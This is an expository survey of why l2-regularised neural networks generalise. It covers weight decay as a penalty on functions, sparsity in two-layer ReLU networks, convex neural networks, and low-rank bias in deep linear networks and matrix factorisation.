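# What l2-regularised deep networks prefer to learn: the norm-based view of generalisation since 2015

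## Background: network size, weight size and the question raised in 2015

The norm-based view of generalisation is a theory of why neural networks predict well on data outside their training set. According to this view, the size of a network's weights matters more than their number. A large network could fit the same examples in many ways, but training finds one with small weights, which lead to good predictions. The idea has roots in the learning theory of the 1990s. It took its present form when *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reported that networks kept improving as they grew beyond the size needed to fit their training data. Practitioners have long pushed weights towards zero by adding a penalty on their squares to the training objective, and much of the theory is about which functions this penalty favours.

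### Networks, losses and penalties

A neural network computes a function by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, H hidden units and k outputs computes

$$y_j=\sum_{h=1}^{H} v_{hj}\,[u_h\cdot x]_+,\qquad [z]_+=\max(z,0),$$

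where $u_h$ holds the weights leading into hidden unit h, and $v_{hj}$ is the weight from that unit to output j. It has H(d+k) weights, and H is its width. (Most networks also give each unit an adjustable constant, the bias, which does not appear in this formula.) Deeper networks put more layers of units between input and output; L stands for the number of layers of weights.

A network that sorts images into k classes gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and N labelled examples. A loss function measures the mismatch between scores and labels as one number, the training loss, which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers step by step. At each step, SGD uses a small batch of examples to estimate the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. The training error is the share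 of the N examples that the trained network misclassifies, and the test error is the share it misclassifies among new examples from the same source. A network generalises well when its test error is not much above its training error. It has overfitted if it fits its training set but fails on new examples.

With l2 regularisation, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\text{training loss}+\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{w} w^2,$$

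where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient for a single weight w is 2λw/L, so a gradient step of size η multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ/L, quite apart from what the data require. Hence the other name, weight decay. For plain gradient descent the penalty and the shrinking are the same thing. They come apart under Adam, a popular training method that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and so rescales the penalty's share of the step as well.

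Capacity measures how rich a set of functions is. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) describes it roughly as the largest number of examples that the set can fit even when their labels are random. If the set can fit any labels on N points, a perfect fit on those points is no evidence that the function will do well on other points.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Every method needs one, since countless functions agree on N examples but differ elsewhere. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a restriction, which rules out some functions, from a preference, which favours some without ruling out any. Weight decay is an explicit preference because it is a separate term in the objective. Implicit regularisation is a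 preference that comes from the training procedure without such a term, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the choice of optimisation algorithm can be enough to create it.

### The older expectation, and Bartlett's doubt

Researchers used to expect too many weights to cause overfitting, and a theorem supported this. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, considered fully connected networks with one hidden layer and W weights. They proved that any learning algorithm given fewer than about W/ε training examples will, for some data distributions, fail a fixed fraction of the time to get its error below ε. The result was influential, but it concerns the worst case, and photographs or digits may be much easier.

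Geman and colleagues used an experiment in 1992 to support their argument that as a network grows, its bias falls and its variance rises. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is how much predictions vary from one training set to the next. Test error would then follow a U-shaped curve as the network grows, and a medium-sized network would do best. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) re-examined those measurements and judged that they had never been strong evidence for a trade-off in neural networks. In Neal's own experiments, both bias and variance fell as networks became wider.

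Theory of the older kind asks for a number of examples that grows at least linearly with the number of weights, as Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, summarised it. Yet networks often did well with far fewer. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, offered a reason. The argument concerns sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth and bounded function of the weighted sum. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights into any unit add up to at most A, and call a training example distinctly correct if the network gets it right with some fixed margin to spare. Then the probability of misclassifying a fresh example exceeds the share of training examples that are not distinctly correct by at most a term of order

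$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with c a constant. The number of hidden units appears nowhere in it. The intuition is that small weights keep a sigmoid unit in the nearly straight part of its curve, so that even a very wide network behaves much like a linear one. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the weights have grown large.

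The term grows much faster with A in deeper networks. Doubling A multiplies it by 8 in a two-layer network and by about 33,000 in a five-layer one. The proof also requires units with bounded output, so it does not cover ReLUs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recounts that later theorems replaced Bartlett's sum of absolute weights with other measures of size, but kept the principle that the size of the weights can limit capacity when their number does not.

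### The width experiments

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the older expectation by training two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks). They reduced the images to 100 pixels and used 50,000 training examples for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. The main runs used no weight decay, dropout (switching units off at random during training) or early stopping, and continued until both training error and training loss were zero.

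Meeting that last condition required a small change to the loss. The usual classification loss only approaches zero as the weights grow without limit, so they changed it to reach exactly zero once the correct class leads by a wide enough margin. This matters for a theory about the size of weights, because under the usual loss the weights have no final size.

On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as more units were added. By the older reasoning, it should have started to rise, because further units add capacity and no benefit. With 100 inputs and ten outputs, each hidden unit has 110 weights, so the network of 32 units has 3,520. From 455 units onwards the weights outnumber the training examples, and even then the test error did not rise. Training with conjugate gradients on the whole training set, without random batches, gave almost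 identical results, so the noise in SGD is not what keeps the wide networks from overfitting.

The wider networks may have generalised better only because they could express the true labelling better. To rule this out, the three researchers trained a small network on all the data (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label with that network's prediction. A network of the same size can represent the new labels exactly, so extra units cannot improve the fit. Test error still fell as width increased, even after training error had reached zero. Next they changed 5 per cent of these labels at random, to see whether large networks would use their spare capacity to fit the noise and generalise worse. They found no significant overfitting, and wider networks still generalised better. Finally, they trained on the original labels with weight decay, choosing its strength on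 held-out data. This improved generalisation slightly, and larger networks still did better.

The experiments are small. The networks have one hidden layer, and the runs with altered labels and with weight decay used only 2,000 training examples, with results averaged over five repetitions. The main finding has held up, with one amendment. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a model grows, test error can fall, then rise until the model is just large enough to fit its training data, then fall again. This pattern is now known as double descent, and the older U-shaped curve is its left-hand part.

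### The conjecture and its three parts

If width was not limiting capacity, something else had to be. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out that most ways of fitting the training set with a large network would predict very badly, yet training somehow did not end up at them. They did not know what measure of complexity was responsible, but conjectured, by analogy with matrix factorisation, that training favours solutions of low norm, where the norm of a network is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Extra units would then help because they allow the network to fit the same data with smaller weights overall. The ideal network would be infinitely wide, with only its norm limited. The same paper proves that weight decay on a wide two-layer network is equivalent to a penalty on the absolute values of its output weights.

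None of the experiments measured a norm, however, and the conjecture joins together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One question is which functions a network with small weights can compute, since the norm measures the weights rather than the predictions. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) make this question precise using the representation cost, the smallest weight penalty with which a given architecture can compute a given function. They regard this cost as the actual inductive bias of learning with very large networks. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) infer that training searches over practically all functions for one that fits the data at low cost.

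Another claim is that training favours small weights. Weight decay builds this into the objective. Without it, someone has to show that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, and in which norm they are small. Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) inferred in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that if this tendency comes from the optimiser, different optimisers should lead to different solutions and different test errors.

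The remaining claim is that when networks generalise well, they do so because their norm is low. This could be false even if the other two claims are true, because a network might have small weights and predict well for some unrelated reason.

### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the question urgent by showing that networks of the kind then in everyday use could fit random training labels with unchanged training settings. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100 per cent accuracy on 50,000 randomly labelled training images from CIFAR-10, while its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, which is chance level. A full-sized Inception fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.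 Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks could also fit the training data when random pixels replaced the images themselves.

Such memorising does not need an elaborate architecture, because a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights can match any labels on any N distinct points in d dimensions. To prove this, one can project the points onto a line so that no two coincide, and place the threshold of one hidden unit just below each projected point. Each unit outputs zero on the points to its left, so one can set the output weights one at a time from left to right, each correcting the network's output at its own point without changing it at the earlier ones.

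The comparison with true labels weakens the older theory. The same architecture and optimiser give good test accuracy with true labels and chance accuracy with random ones, so architecture and optimiser alone cannot explain the difference. An explanation has to involve the data or the particular weights that training reaches, and the size of those weights is an obvious candidate.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with and without the usual regularisers. The table gives their test accuracies on true labels, in per cent, without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or dropout.

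| Network and data | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75 | 86.03 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07 | 77.36 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39 | 53.35 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51 | 50.39 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80 | 67.18 |

They concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The CIFAR-10 rows agree with the slight gain reported in 2014. The ImageNet row fits less well, since weight decay alone added more than seven points there. Weight decay also hindered memorisation in one case, where AlexNet failed to converge on random labels. This would be expected if fitting random labels takes larger weights than fitting true ones.

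Direct measurements support the same conclusion. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that a VGG convolutional network had a larger norm, relative to its margin, after training on random CIFAR-10 labels than after training on true ones, and that the difference widened as the training set grew. So the norm can distinguish memorising from learning. It is less clear whether it can rank networks that have all learned from true labels, and Zhang and colleagues had already found evidence against this. In a linear model with more weights than examples, SGD started from zero provably reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, because every step adds a multiple of some training input and only one combination of those inputs fits all the labels. They computed this minimum-norm fit on MNIST with a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs. Its norm was about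 220 and its test error 1.2 per cent. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6 per cent. The two fits use different features, so their norms are not strictly comparable, but a low norm on its own clearly did not identify the better predictor.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that classical theory has theorems connecting the low capacity of a set of functions with good generalisation, but none they know of that does the same for the low norm of a single fitted network. Neyshabur describes a way round this, which is to bound the capacity of the set of all functions whose norm is no larger than that of the fitted network. Noisy labels limit this approach. If even the best possible predictor is wrong on a fraction q of fresh examples, a network that fits every training label has a gap of at least q between test and training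 error, so no bound on that gap can fall below q, however many examples there are.

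## How a penalty on weights becomes a penalty on functions

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, some with a much larger penalty than others. The representation cost counts only the cheapest of them:

$$R(f)=\min_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}\;\frac{1}{L}\sum_{w\in\theta} w^2 .$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of a network and $f_\theta$ for the function they compute. If no weights of the given architecture compute f, the penalty on f is infinite.

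Penalised training over weights is then the same problem as penalised fitting over functions:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\text{loss}(f_\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{w\in\theta} w^2\Big]=\min_f\big[\text{loss}(f)+\lambda R(f)\big].$$

All settings of the weights can be grouped by the function they produce. The loss is constant within a group, so the best member is the one with the smallest penalty, and that penalty is R(f). Minimising the regularised loss over weights is therefore the same as minimising it over functions, with R(f) as the penalty. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) gives this identity for any loss that depends only on the function, and treats two functions as the same if they agree on a chosen set of inputs.

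The training loss depends on f only at the N training inputs. Among functions that fit the training data equally well, minimising the regularised loss selects one with the smallest R, so R determines what the network predicts everywhere else. R depends on the architecture and the penalty, not on the data. Its definition does not show which functions have a small R, but for two-layer networks some algebra gives most of the answer.

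### Two layers: from squares to products

A ReLU passes positive factors straight through: $[az]_+=a[z]_+$ for any a > 0. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a and dividing its outgoing weight by a therefore changes nothing in the output:

$$\frac{v}{a}\,[a\,u\cdot x]_+=v\,[u\cdot x]_+ .$$

*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) points out that this rescaling symmetry lets the weights behind a single function grow arbitrarily large, so the size of one particular set of weights is a poor guide to the function's complexity.

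Rescaling a unit's weights can change the penalty even when the function stays the same. Suppose a unit has outgoing weight 8 and an incoming weight vector $u$ of length 2, where the length $\|u\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The penalty is half the sum of all the squared weights, or (64 + 4)/2 = 34. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one makes both sizes 4, which leaves the function unchanged but lowers the penalty to (16 + 16)/2 = 16. Repeating the step gives an outgoing weight of 2 and an incoming length of 8, and the penalty returns to 34. The product of the two sizes is 16 in all three cases.

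The general rule is

$$\tfrac12\big(\|u\|^2+v^2\big)=|v|\,\|u\|+\tfrac12\big(|v|-\|u\|\big)^2 .$$

Since the last term is never negative, the left side is at least $|v|\,\|u\|$, which is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. Rescaling doesn't change the product. It changes only the last term, which is zero when the two sizes are equal, and the factor $a=\sqrt{|v|/\|u\|}$ makes them equal. In the example, $a$ is 2, and the 34 is the sum of the product, 16, and the last term, 18, which rescaling removes.

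One can balance every unit separately in this way. For a two-layer network with one output, the representation cost is therefore

$$R(f)=\min\sum_{h=1}^{H}|v_h|\,\|u_h\| ,$$

where the minimum runs over all sets of units that together compute f. This minimum still matters after balancing. Two units with the same incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights 3 and −1 cost 4 in total, while a single unit with outgoing weight 2 computes the same function for 2.

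A last rescaling gives every unit an incoming weight vector of length 1 and moves the whole product into the outgoing weight, so the cost becomes $\sum_h|v_h|$. Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2014 that weight decay on both layers selects the same functions as the penalty $\lambda\sum_h|v_h|$ on the outgoing weights alone, with each unit's incoming weight vector constrained to length at most 1. The optimal weights differ, as they are balanced in the first problem and normalised in the second. With several outputs, the length of a unit's outgoing weight vector replaces $|v_h|$.

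The theorem concerns networks without biases. Ongie and Parhi include biases but don't penalise them, and add an unpenalised linear term directly from input to output. The same algebra then applies, and the resulting penalty on the function measures only the part that is not a straight line or flat plane.

### Why few units stay active

An l1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of absolute values, tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Raising an outgoing weight from zero adds λ to the penalty for each unit of increase, so the weight stays at zero unless raising it lowers the loss at a faster rate than λ. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a small first increase adds almost nothing, and nearly every hidden unit ends up with some weight.

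Weight decay is a squared penalty, but it acts like an l1 penalty here because a unit's contribution is a product of two trainable sizes, its outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector. For a contribution of size c, the penalty is smallest when both sizes are $\sqrt c$, and half the sum of their squares is then c, not c².

The best function also needs no more than N units, where N is the number of training inputs. Each unit produces a list of N numbers, one per input, and the network's predictions are a weighted sum of these lists. If more than N units are active, their lists are linearly dependent, so one can shift the outgoing weights along the dependence without changing any training prediction. At least one of the two directions does not increase $\sum_h|v_h|$. Moving in that direction until an outgoing weight reaches zero removes a unit, and repeating this leaves at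 most N.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, obtains the same limit from Carathéodory's theorem, a result about weighted sums of vectors. The argument works even with infinitely many units to choose from. Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, had already proved that l1 penalties keep their sparsity in that setting, including when the candidates form a continuum.

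The limit of N units guarantees only that some optimal solution is this small. Others may use more units, since splitting a unit into two identical halves leaves the objective unchanged. The limit also does not prevent memorising, because the network Zhang and colleagues used to show that any labels can be fitted has exactly N hidden units. If weight decay prevents overfitting, it must do so through the total $\sum_h|v_h|$, and the number of active units is a by-product.

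### Convex neural networks

The l1 form of the problem was familiar before 2014. *Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, 2005) considers a network that contains every possible hidden unit, one for each choice of incoming weights, so training only has to choose the outgoing weights. An l1 penalty leaves all but a finite number of these at zero, so the result is an ordinary network.

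When only the outgoing weights vary, predictions are linear in them, so the penalised loss is convex for the squared error, the usual classification loss and many others. Every local minimum is then a global one. The objective in ordinary training is not convex, because swapping two hidden units gives a second, equally good setting of the weights, but the average of the two settings is usually a worse network.

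Bengio and colleagues worked with sign and tanh units instead of ReLUs, and proved for one classification loss, the hinge loss, that N + 1 active units suffice. Their algorithm inserts one unit at a time. Let $q_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction on example t. A candidate unit h can improve the objective only if

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{N} q_t\,h(x_t)\Big|>\lambda .$$

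The algorithm looks among the infinitely many possible units for the one with the largest such sum, adds it, and readjusts all the outgoing weights. When the largest sum is below λ, the current network is a global minimum.

The difficulty now lies in finding the best candidate. For sign units, this means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, it takes only about N³ steps. For ReLUs, Bach looked for a convex approximation that would give a polynomial-time algorithm with guarantees, but did not find one.

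Neyshabur and colleagues connected this idealised network to ordinary training. The convex network selects from all possible units, whereas an ordinary network with weight decay learns a limited number, H. With N training examples, N + 1 units are enough for an optimal selection, so the two problems have the same solutions when H > N. This makes part of the 2014 conjecture precise. Adding units can lower the best achievable penalised loss only until the width reaches N + 1. For one output and 50,000 training examples, the guarantee begins at 50,001 hidden units, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

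### Penalising only the output weights gives a kernel method

The l1 behaviour depends on training both layers. If the hidden units are drawn at random and kept fixed, and the squared penalty applies only to the outgoing weights, the penalty stays a sum of squares because there is no longer a product of two trainable sizes.

This changes which solutions have a low penalty. Suppose sixteen fixed units are nearly identical and share a total outgoing weight of 16. The sum of squares is 256 if one unit carries all the weight and 16 if the weight is spread evenly, while the sum of absolute values is 16 in both cases. A squared penalty on the outgoing weights of fixed units therefore favours spreading weight over as many of them as possible, and does not push towards a small active set.

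As the number of random units grows, the method becomes a kernel method. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs. Here it is the product of a random unit's outputs on the two inputs, averaged over the distribution of random units. The fitted function is a weighted sum of N known functions, one for each of the N training inputs, each giving the similarity to that input. N functions also suffice under the l1 penalty, but, as Bach stresses, they are not known in advance. They depend on the labels, so they have to be found by training.

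Bach shows that a function's kernel penalty is never below its l1 penalty, so every function with a finite kernel penalty also has a finite l1 penalty. The converse fails even for a single hidden unit with incoming weights of length 1. Its l1 penalty is at most 1, but its kernel penalty is generally infinite, because the squared penalty is infinite when all the weight is on one of infinitely many units. The kernel method is more convenient, though, because its penalty is often easy to compute and it can be fitted with standard methods.

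### Limits of networks, and when the minimisers match

The functions considered so far are those that some finite network computes exactly. They do not include x² on the interval from 0 to 1, because a finite ReLU network produces only straight pieces joined at kinks. But a network can approximate x² with n straight pieces whose slope increases by 2/n at each kink. If biases and the free linear term are not penalised, the penalty is the sum of these slope changes, 2(n − 1)/n. As n grows, the approximation error goes to zero while the penalty stays below 2. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) calls a function like this, the limit of ever wider networks whose penalty stays bounded, an infinite-width network.

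Without such limits, a search over functions may have no best answer, only a sequence of better and better ones. Ongie and Parhi therefore extend the representation cost to them. The extended cost of f is the lowest cost at which networks can approximate f as closely as one likes:

$$R(f)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\;\inf\big\{\text{penalty of }\theta:\ |f_\theta(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon\text{ for all }x\big\},$$

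for inputs from a closed and bounded region. Under this definition x² costs 2. A sudden step from 0 to 1 has infinite cost. Two nearly identical ReLUs with outgoing weights n and −n can imitate it, by computing $n[z+1/n]_+-n[z]_+$, but their cost of 2n grows without limit as the step sharpens.

Even at a fixed width, a limit of networks may not be a network of the same size. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, proved that with one hidden layer, the limit is a network of the same width provided it has no jumps. With two hidden layers this is false. They constructed a function that networks with hidden layers of 4 and 6 units approach arbitrarily closely but never equal. When such networks are trained to match its values and slopes, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the weights diverge. A positive weight penalty prevents this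 divergence. For one hidden layer, and for losses that measure the fit over a whole region, Martinet and Bungert also showed that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the solutions approach best-fitting networks with the smallest possible weights, so very weak weight decay in effect chooses between equally good fits.

Ongie and Parhi prove that training over weights and fitting over functions have the same lowest achievable value for every continuous loss, even though, once the cost covers limits, the second search includes functions that no finite network computes. The values also agree when the function must fit every example exactly, if two conditions hold. Networks must be able to produce any outputs on the training inputs, and some fixed power of the cost must obey the triangle inequality and scale regularly when the function is multiplied by a constant. Whenever the values agree, weights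 that solve the training problem give a function that solves the fitting problem.

For a best function to correspond to best weights, three further conditions must hold: a finite network must compute the function, that network's own penalty must be no higher than the extended penalty, and some setting of the weights must attain this penalty. Two-layer ReLU networks meet all three. As long as the training inputs are varied enough to determine a linear function with a constant term, at least one best function has N or fewer active units, and balancing its weights attains the penalty, so any width of at least N is enough. The same framework recovers kernel methods, whose penalty is the square of an ordinary norm, and extends to deeper networks, where the geometry is less familiar.

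All these theorems describe global minimisers of the penalised loss. Ongie and Parhi deliberately set aside the optimisation algorithm, and training may well end somewhere else. Part of the two-layer result still holds at any local minimum. Rescaling a unit does not affect the loss, so the penalty must already be as low as rescaling can make it, which means every unit is balanced. But there may still be many units, and another network may compute the same function with a smaller penalty. Bengio and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on small problems with two inputs, where they could calculate the true optimum. Inserting units by an approximate search did not reliably come close to it, but adding a few rounds of ordinary gradient training on both layers did.

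## Linear networks: depth turns the penalty towards low rank

In a linear network, which has no ReLUs, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so L layers together multiply it by the single matrix $M=W_L\cdots W_1$. Training such a network is a form of matrix factorisation, because it searches for M as a product of matrices. If every hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers, a network of any depth can produce any matrix M of the right shape. Extra layers then add no new functions but change the penalty on each one, so linear networks isolate the effect of depth on the penalty.

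### The cost of a matrix

Every matrix M factors as $USV^\top$, where U and V only rotate or reflect and S is diagonal. The diagonal entries of S are the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$, the factors by which M stretches its input along perpendicular directions. The rank of M is the number of non-zero singular values, which is also the number of dimensions its outputs span.

A cheap way to build M is to give every layer an equal share of the stretching. Each layer gets $S^{1/L}$, with $V^\top$ attached to the first layer and U to the last. Rotations do not change the sum of squared entries, written $\|W\|_F^2$, so this sum is $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ in every layer, and the average over the L layers is the same. No other factorisation is cheaper, because

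$$\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_F^2\Big)^{1/L}\;\le\;\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_F^2 .$$

The left-hand step is Hölder's inequality for singular values, and the right-hand one is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which also gave the two-layer ReLU cost. The representation cost of a linear network is therefore

$$R(M)=\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L},$$

a formula that Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, prove for fully connected networks with several outputs. Raising this sum to the power L/2 gives the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/L. At two layers the cost is the plain sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. As L grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ tends to 1 for every non-zero σ, so the cost tends to the rank.

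Take two matrices, one with singular values 4 and 4, the other with 9 and 0.

| Layers | Power 2/L | Cost of 4 and 4 | Cost of 9 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 81 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5.04 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The penalty is smaller for the rank-two matrix with one or two layers, and for the rank-one matrix with three or more. Multiplying both matrices by the same constant multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so this ordering does not depend on scale. It changes with depth because small singular values add more to the penalty in deeper networks. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 at two layers, 0.1 at four and about 0.4 at ten. In a deep network, removing a weak direction altogether therefore lowers the penalty a good deal, while shrinking a strong one lowers it only a little.

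With more than two layers, the penalty is also no longer convex. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1 at any depth. Their average, with entries (½, ½), has a penalty of 1 at two layers but 1.41 at four. The average of two matrices can thus have a larger penalty than either one, which cannot happen with a norm.

This makes the penalised problem harder to solve. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, show that with two or more hidden layers the regularised loss has several local minima of different ranks. Minima whose rank is too low to fit the data are easy to avoid, but plain gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is higher than necessary. They prove that SGD always has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one and, for small enough λ and step size, no chance of jumping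 back. The jump to a lower rank may still take a very long time.

Depth has this effect only in networks with several outputs. With one output, M is a single row, and its only singular value is the row's length. The penalty is then that length raised to the power 2/L, which ranks all linear functions in the same order at every depth.

### The same functions in other architectures

This last result depends on the layers being fully connected. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared three architectures that can each represent every linear function $\beta\cdot x$ of d inputs, but the smallest l2 penalty needed to represent a given function differs between them.

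In a diagonal network, each input has its own chain of L weights, and the chains meet only at the output. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of the weights in chain i. For a given $\beta_i$, the l2 penalty is smallest when these weights have equal magnitude, so the minimum total penalty is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/L}$. With two layers this is the l1 penalty, and with more layers it favours sparse vectors, those with few non-zero entries, even more strongly.

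In their convolutional network, each hidden layer has d units. The units all apply the same d weights to the layer below, but each starts at a different position and wraps round at the end. The Fourier transform rewrites a sequence of d numbers as a sum of d waves, and a convolution multiplies each wave's coefficient by a separate number. A convolutional network is therefore a diagonal network acting on waves instead of inputs, and its penalty is $\sum_i|\hat\beta_i|^{2/L}$, where $\hat\beta$ holds the Fourier coefficients of β. This penalty favours functions made of few frequencies.

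Suppose each network has 100 inputs and two layers. One function gives a single input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, and another gives all 100 inputs a weight of 0.1. Both weight vectors have length 1, so both functions have a penalty of 1 in a fully connected network. In a diagonal network, the penalty is 1 for the single input and 10 for the equal weights. In a convolutional network these penalties are reversed, because equal weights form a single wave of frequency zero, while a single spike contains every frequency equally.

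Gunasekar and colleagues note that practical convolutional networks use filters much narrower than their input, which can change the bias again. Dai and colleagues extend the results to networks with several outputs, where a diagonal network favours matrices with few non-zero columns, so that most inputs have no effect on the outputs. They also treat linear residual networks, which add together the outputs of component networks of different depths. The penalty approaches that of the shallowest component for functions with very small coefficients, and that of the deepest component for functions with very large ones.

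They then ask which penalties on linear functions at least one architecture can produce. For single-output linear networks without shared weights, an l_p quasi-norm is possible exactly when 2/p is a whole number. No such network can produce the elastic net, which combines an l1 penalty with a squared l2 penalty.

### Training without a penalty: the nuclear-norm conjecture

The 2014 conjecture about ordinary networks drew on matrix factorisation, and researchers returned to matrix factorisation to find out whether gradient descent favours low norms without weight decay. The usual test is matrix completion, in which a model is given some entries of a matrix, such as viewers' ratings of films, and must predict the rest. The given entries are the training set and the hidden ones are the test set. Matrix sensing is a more general problem in which each observation is a weighted sum of entries.

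Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, generated 50-by-50 matrices and tried to recover them from random measurements. They used 300 measurements for a rank-two matrix, far too few to determine a 50-by-50 matrix without further assumptions. They wrote the unknown matrix as $UU^\top$, with $U$ a full 50-by-50 matrix so that nothing limited the rank, and ran gradient descent on $U$. When they started close to zero and took small steps, they recovered the matrix well, and its nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible. With 25 measurements, too few for any recovery, gradient descent still reached solutions of low nuclear norm.

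They conjectured that this becomes exact in the limit of infinitely small steps (gradient flow) and a starting point that shrinks towards zero. If the solutions converge to one that fits the data, that solution would have the smallest nuclear norm of all that fit. Since the nuclear norm is the two-layer representation cost, unpenalised training would end where training with vanishingly weak weight decay ends. They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. In that case, the path of gradient flow has an explicit formula.

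*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for commuting measurements and a start at a small multiple of the identity matrix, unpenalised gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm at every depth, whenever it converges to an exact fit. Weight decay on L layers instead penalises the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/L. In one of the paper's examples, gradient flow ends at the diagonal matrix with entries (1, 1, 0, …, 0). Changing the (1,2) and (2,1) entries from 0 to a small ε still fits the data and changes the first two singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. This leaves their sum unchanged but lowers the sum of their p-th powers for every p between 0 and 1. With three or more layers, 2/L is below 1, so weight decay would move away from the solution where unpenalised training stays.

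Their experiments did show an effect of depth, however. They used factorisations with two, three and four layers to complete random 100-by-100 matrices of rank five and ten. When many entries were observed, all depths recovered the original matrix, which was also the solution with the minimum nuclear norm. When few were observed, the factorisations found solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-norm solution. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that is 2 for two equal singular values and close to 1 when one of them dominates. Three and four layers lowered the effective rank further than two and recovered the matrix more accurately.

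Arora and colleagues trace this to the speed at which singular values change. If the layers start out balanced, as they nearly are when all weights are close to zero, then under gradient flow each singular value of M changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=L\,\sigma^{\,2-2/L}\,g,$$

where g measures how strongly the loss pulls in that direction. For equal g, a singular value of 0.1 moves 10 times as fast as one of 0.01 at two layers and about 32 times as fast at four. Directions that get ahead early therefore stay ahead, and may fit the data before the others have grown at all.

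### Learning one rank at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, turned this idea into an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. It starts from zero and runs gradient descent over matrices of rank one. If the result is not the best possible fit, it raises the allowed rank by one, adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent again. Under technical assumptions, they show that gradient flow on a two-layer network follows the same path when it starts vanishingly close to zero. When every entry of the matrix is observed, one can calculate the timing, and a component of strength 4 appears in a quarter of the time that one of strength 1 takes.

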